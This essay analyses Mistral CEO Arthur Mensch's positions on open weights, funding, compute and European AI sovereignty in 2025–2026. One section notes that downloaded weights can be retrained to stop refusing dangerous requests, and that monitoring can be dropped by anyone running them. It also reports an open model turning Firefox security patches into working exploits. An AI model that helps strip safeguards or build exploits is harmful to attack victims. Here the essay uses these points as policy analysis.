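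In June 2026 Mensch promised that Mistral would release its upcoming models as open weights. On 6 October Mistral presented Large 4, a trillion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's recent chips, and it planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Large 4 scored 38.4 on the Intelligence Index, far above the 14 of Mistral's Medium 3.5, so Mensch had some basis for his prediction in September that the next generation would close the gap "very significantly". But all seven open models ahead of it were Chinese, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher at $0.27 per task, against $1.13 for Large 4, 송 reported. The improvement came with a large increase in compute, which Mensch said Mistral had been raising money to buy, so it is weak evidence that sharing was what Mistral needed.

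### Released weights cannot be recalled

The main safety objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back, even if someone later discovers that the model is useful for serious crime. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded open weights, they can run the model without supervision and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

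In 2024, Mensch told TIME that he saw no risk in open release. He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody had banned even though people could write malware with it, and said that regulators should look at applications instead. Asked whether he might ever hold back a model because of what it could do, he answered, "Not in the foreseeable future," since Mistral's models had "predictable capabilities". He also argued that open-source technologies were the safest, because open source was how people had learned to govern software collectively.

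The comparison with C is weaker now, because a capable model can do much of the skilled work that a programming language leaves to the programmer. In October 2026 researchers showed this on the browser Firefox with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the update reaches users, so attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

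Mensch's position still has some merit. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws and update faster, and they can run it on private code without sending it to anyone. Attackers may also get help from closed models, so an open release adds danger only through what it enables beyond that. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability means that defenders with access to the best closed models have some time to prepare, but also that an ability that looks safe behind a provider's controls may be available without those controls about half a year later.

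The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two strongest models for 18 days because of the US government's security concerns, and Huxiu described European banks and hospitals suddenly losing their best tools. Mensch sees someone else's ability to cut off access as a reason to prefer open weights, while people worried about misuse see it as the safeguard that open weights remove. Mozilla noted that American politicians debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

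Harvey's margins and Mistral's revenue measure what open models are worth to their users, but the victims of an attack are usually other people, so these figures don't help settle the matter. Mensch has become less confident that AI systems are predictable. In the September interview, in which he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", he said that agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral sells monitoring for this purpose. It can protect a business that wants to control its own agents, but someone who downloads the weights to attack others can leave it out.

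## How Mensch argued to investors and governments

After R1's release, anyone raising money for an AI company had to explain what the money was for. If DeepSeek could train a strong model for a few million dollars, investors had reason to ask why other developers were worth tens of billions. In the week that technology shares fell, one investor told Fortune (2025) that it was "a gut check relative to valuations". Mistral was much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it faced the same question.

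### "We have plenty"

Mensch told investors that Mistral had enough money and would stay independent. At Davos on 21 January 2025, he said that the company was "not for sale" and that a stock-market listing was "the plan". He also said, "Startups are always raising money, but we have plenty." Berthelot and Lacqua reported that he added that competing with larger rivals could require new funds. Mistral had raised €600 million the year before, at a valuation of €5.8 billion. In February, after R1, he told Business Insider that Mistral was well capitalised and was not spending "hundreds of billions". In March, he told Goldman that a listing was the natural path for a company that wanted to stay independent, but that he was not planning one yet.

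Goldman saw a practical weakness in this position. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon backed Anthropic, but Mistral had no large technology company to guarantee it thousands of chips for years ahead. Mensch was already trying to fix that with a French data centre, announced in February, which was to cost more than Mistral had ever raised.

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March, he urged European telecoms companies to invest in large data centres too, as Salvioli reported in *Mensch, CEO of Mistral Ai*. He argued that AI was a chance to spread cloud computing among more companies, "not just the Americans". In the same speech he praised DeepSeek's R1 model as efficient and as a sign that open source was starting to succeed. He was therefore already calling for more computing power within weeks of R1's release, before 2026.

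### From ASML to Samsung

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led Mistral's next funding round in 2025. It put in €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion total and took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software vendor Kilo. Mistral then borrowed for the first time, raising €722 million to pay for data centres with Nvidia chips. Kilo lists a site near Paris due to open around June 2026, a €1.2 billion site in Sweden planned for 2027, and 200 megawatts of planned capacity.

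In September 2026 Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. It was the largest equity round any European technology company had raised and brought Mistral's total funding to about €6 billion, as Butcher (2026) reported in *Mistral's first investor says it is "uniquely positioned" as a Western counterpart*.

Mistral's pitch to investors had changed little by the time Butcher interviewed Paul Murphy, the first investor to join its board. Murphy said that for many business uses "you actually don't need to be at the frontier", because companies care about errors, speed, price and whether the software solves their problem. He expected trained models to become a commodity and the value to shift to adapting them. Mistral could have raised another €10 billion to chase the best models, he said, but "that's not the business strategy". He thought that debt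 could pay for much of the planned infrastructure, and that finding energy and suitable sites quickly enough would be harder than finding money. Murphy has an interest in presenting the company well, but his account matches the strategy Mensch described in 2025, which was to spend less than the American leaders and earn money from customers who want control. The main change is that more of the spending now goes on data centres.

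### Davos, January 2026

Mensch talked to governments less about cost and more about who controls the technology. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei defended the American ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. He said the ban was slowing Chinese progress and compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Mensch, who dismissed Hassabis's estimate of China's lag as a "fairy tale", also said that China "does well without Nvidia chips", TahawulTech reported. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so its early success doesn't support that claim.

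In the same interview Mensch said that Europe should not rely on Chinese open models "in critical applications" and needed to be able to train its own. This is compatible with his praise of Chinese models, because if they are as good as he said, a European developer can't win customers on quality alone, so Mensch also offered control. But he did not say which applications count as critical, and by September Mistral was hosting Chinese open-weight models for its own customers. He drew a more relaxed conclusion for countries outside Europe. In February 2026 he called open source a "safer bet" for India and others that want to run AI on local infrastructure, according to PYMNTS.

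### Testimony to the National Assembly

On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. The official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), contains his most detailed case for more computing power.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what it costs to produce a token. Mensch answered in units of electrical power, because Mistral plans its projects that way. He said that building one gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or about $10 billion a year. A company that runs it well can earn about $20 billion a year by selling tokens, which leaves a gross margin of around 50%. That margin has to cover research and the training of new models.

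An investment of $50 billion should therefore bring in $100 billion over five years. Mensch added that customers would need to get $200 billion of value from it, since they usually pay no more than half of what a technology is worth to them. He admitted that the industry had not completely reached that balance. This makes the 50% margin a target, which depends on demand that did not yet fully exist. He said companies invest early anyway because they can raise their prices once they have captured the market.

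Mistral's target was one gigawatt by 2029, which Mensch called "still insufficient". By September, Butcher was giving the date as 2030. The sites Mensch described to the deputies were far smaller, with 25 megawatts in Sweden, clusters of 40 megawatts elsewhere and a French project of 80 megawatts for 2027. At the price Mensch gave, a gigawatt would cost about twice Mistral's September valuation.

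His figures for Europe were larger still, and they were inconsistent. Mistral spent the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and he expected all of Europe to do the same within three to four years, which he put at about €1 trillion a year. He also expected each European to need about one kilowatt of AI capacity within five years, or 400 gigawatts in total, at a cost of some $20 trillion. At $20 billion of revenue per gigawatt, €1 trillion of spending would pay for only about 50 gigawatts. Both forecasts also rely on the experience of an AI company whose engineers, he said, no longer write code by hand. By comparison, Huxiu reports that only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

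Mensch thought Europe had about two years to act. France has an average electricity surplus of nearly nine gigawatts, and he expected American companies to buy most of it for their own data centres unless Europeans moved first. Electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of a token, so if Europe supplied only the power, 90% of the value would go to others. He said Europe had to start investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" immediately.

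His main request to governments was for public procurement, not for all this money. Public spending is close to half of Europe's GDP, and he wanted governments to direct more of their digital spending to companies that do their research in Europe, instead of spreading subsidies thinly. The reason is partly that lenders will finance the data centre if Mistral knows who will buy its tokens for the next several years, which lets it build before its rivals do. Public customers then accounted for about 20% of its software revenue. He also asked governments to issue building permits faster and reserve electricity for AI.

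On regulation, he asked for simpler rules that are the same in every country. He complained about overlapping laws on personal data, copyright and AI, but said the heaviest burden was the different labour law, taxes and share-option rules in each member state. In Barcelona he had said that the EU's AI Act was "not our biggest problem" and that the fragmented market was. He rejected using regulation to protect European companies, because large American ones can more easily afford to comply and have more lobbyists in Brussels. Yet Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, who testified beside him, supported a European preference in public purchasing and a strict legal definition of a "sovereign" cloud. Those rules are also protective, although they favour some suppliers rather than adding duties for all.

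DeepSeek came up once, when Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's president, said that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made heavy use of distillation and asked whether it was a good way to catch up. Mensch replied that Mistral uses distillation on a massive scale to offer customers cheaper models, but also has to train its own large models, at great expense, to know and control what is in them. He concluded that distillation lowers a company's costs but does not make up for lost time. Latombe had asked about learning from a competitor's model, and Mensch answered about shrinking one's own, so he left open how much DeepSeek had gained from others. Even so, his answer counts against the popular view of R1 as a cheap way to catch up.

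A month later the French government announced €655 million of investment in AI, which would pay for about 15 megawatts at Mensch's price. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called the sum derisory compared with the hundreds of billions spent in America.

### "Build or surrender"

In her annual address in September 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, took a different view of what Europe needed. She said Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, called this a major shift from the year before, when European AI was described as "essential to Europe's future independence". The initiatives listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) concentrate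 on using AI in fields where Europe has good data, such as health, transport and manufacturing.

Her policy was less one-sided than that sentence. In July the Commission had launched a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of Politico's reporting. The Commission was also backing a consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, that was training an open model for all the EU's official languages. She and Mensch disagreed mainly about what should come first.

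Mensch replied on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay titled "Build or surrender". He wrote that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He compared this with the internet, where Europeans built applications on other people's platforms and now pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He thought AI would be worse because the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, while the owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version. On 20 October he said Europe would get "leftovers" if it only built applications.

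In the essay, Mensch also responded to the argument that Europe could use open models. He accepted that anyone can download, run and inspect them, but argued that those who do not contribute have no say in what is released next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *Mistral-Chef*.

Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thought it unrealistic to start a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now and wanted the money spent on applications. Huxiu reports that he also conceded that European companies are at a disadvantage because they get the newest American models later than American companies do. Caudron argued in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe needs the most useful models, not the most powerful. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive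 of the German translation company DeepL, sided with Mensch. He said that as companies spend on AI models what they used to spend on engineers' salaries, that money will leave Europe unless Europe has models to sell.

Cornelißen agreed with Mensch about dependence but applied the argument to Mistral as well. A company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still depends on someone else's model, though under a more familiar legal system. On 26 October customers were still waiting for the weights of Large 4 and did not know what licence would come with them. Cornelißen's remedy is to be able to switch suppliers, which costs far less than a frontier laboratory. Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in his argument, since Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. Cornelißen pointed out that companies such as Legora, which build on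 bought models, have the opposite interest.

Much of the dispute depends on whether models become interchangeable. If they do, Europe can buy them from whoever is cheapest, and von der Leyen's priorities make sense. Mensch's case is stronger for defence and cybersecurity, where a government may need the best available system and can't risk losing access to it. Huxiu adds an argument that holds even if Mistral never builds a leading model. Europe built the Galileo satellite system although American GPS was free, and having an alternative has since put it in a better negotiating position. A second-best European model could hold down the price of American ones in the same way. This argument is more modest than Mensch's and fits better with Murphy's view that most business customers don't need frontier models.

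### Does this contradict what he said in 2025?

Mensch did not say that his appeals for computing power revised what he had said about DeepSeek. In Barcelona he talked about both without basing either on the other. At the National Assembly, Latombe, not Mensch, mentioned DeepSeek, and the reported passages of the October essay do not mention it. The idea that the two arguments conflict is therefore an inference.

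They fit together fairly well on training. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral needed tens of megawatts to train its models, a small part of the gigawatt it wanted, and that one chip takes about two kilowatts. At that rate, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would draw about four megawatts, while a gigawatt would run 500,000 chips. Someone can believe that V3 was cheap to train and still want a gigawatt to serve customers, particularly if cheaper answers lead people to ask for more of them. His remark about capital needs just before R1 is consistent with this.

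His view of what it costs to put AI to use has changed more. By his 2026 figures, the $100 billion he thought unnecessary in 2025 would buy two of the 400 gigawatts Europe needs. The earlier remark can be defended if a company's first use of AI is treated separately from the supply of a whole continent. Mensch's testimony also suggests a reason for the change, since he said that handing an agent a full day's work had become possible only six months earlier. But an investor who heard in 2025 that Mistral could compete without enormous sums would not have expected Mensch to ask Europe for hundreds of billions fifteen months later.

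He had also become more willing to credit compute for the quality of his own models. In October 2026, he said Large 4 was a "technological leap" because Mistral had trained it with much more computing power, and that the company was only a few months from catching up with the Americans, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Amodei had made a similar argument against the popular reading of R1.

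Mensch's statements on openness are harder to reconcile. In 2025 he welcomed DeepSeek's release because Mistral could build on it. In 2026 he warned Europe that relying on what others choose to publish is a form of dependence. A developer that publishes its own models can hold both views, since it contributes to the shared pool of open work as well as using it. But the flywheel had seemed to let smaller developers keep up without matching the leaders' budgets, and according to the October essay, governments will have to pay for frontier training anyway.
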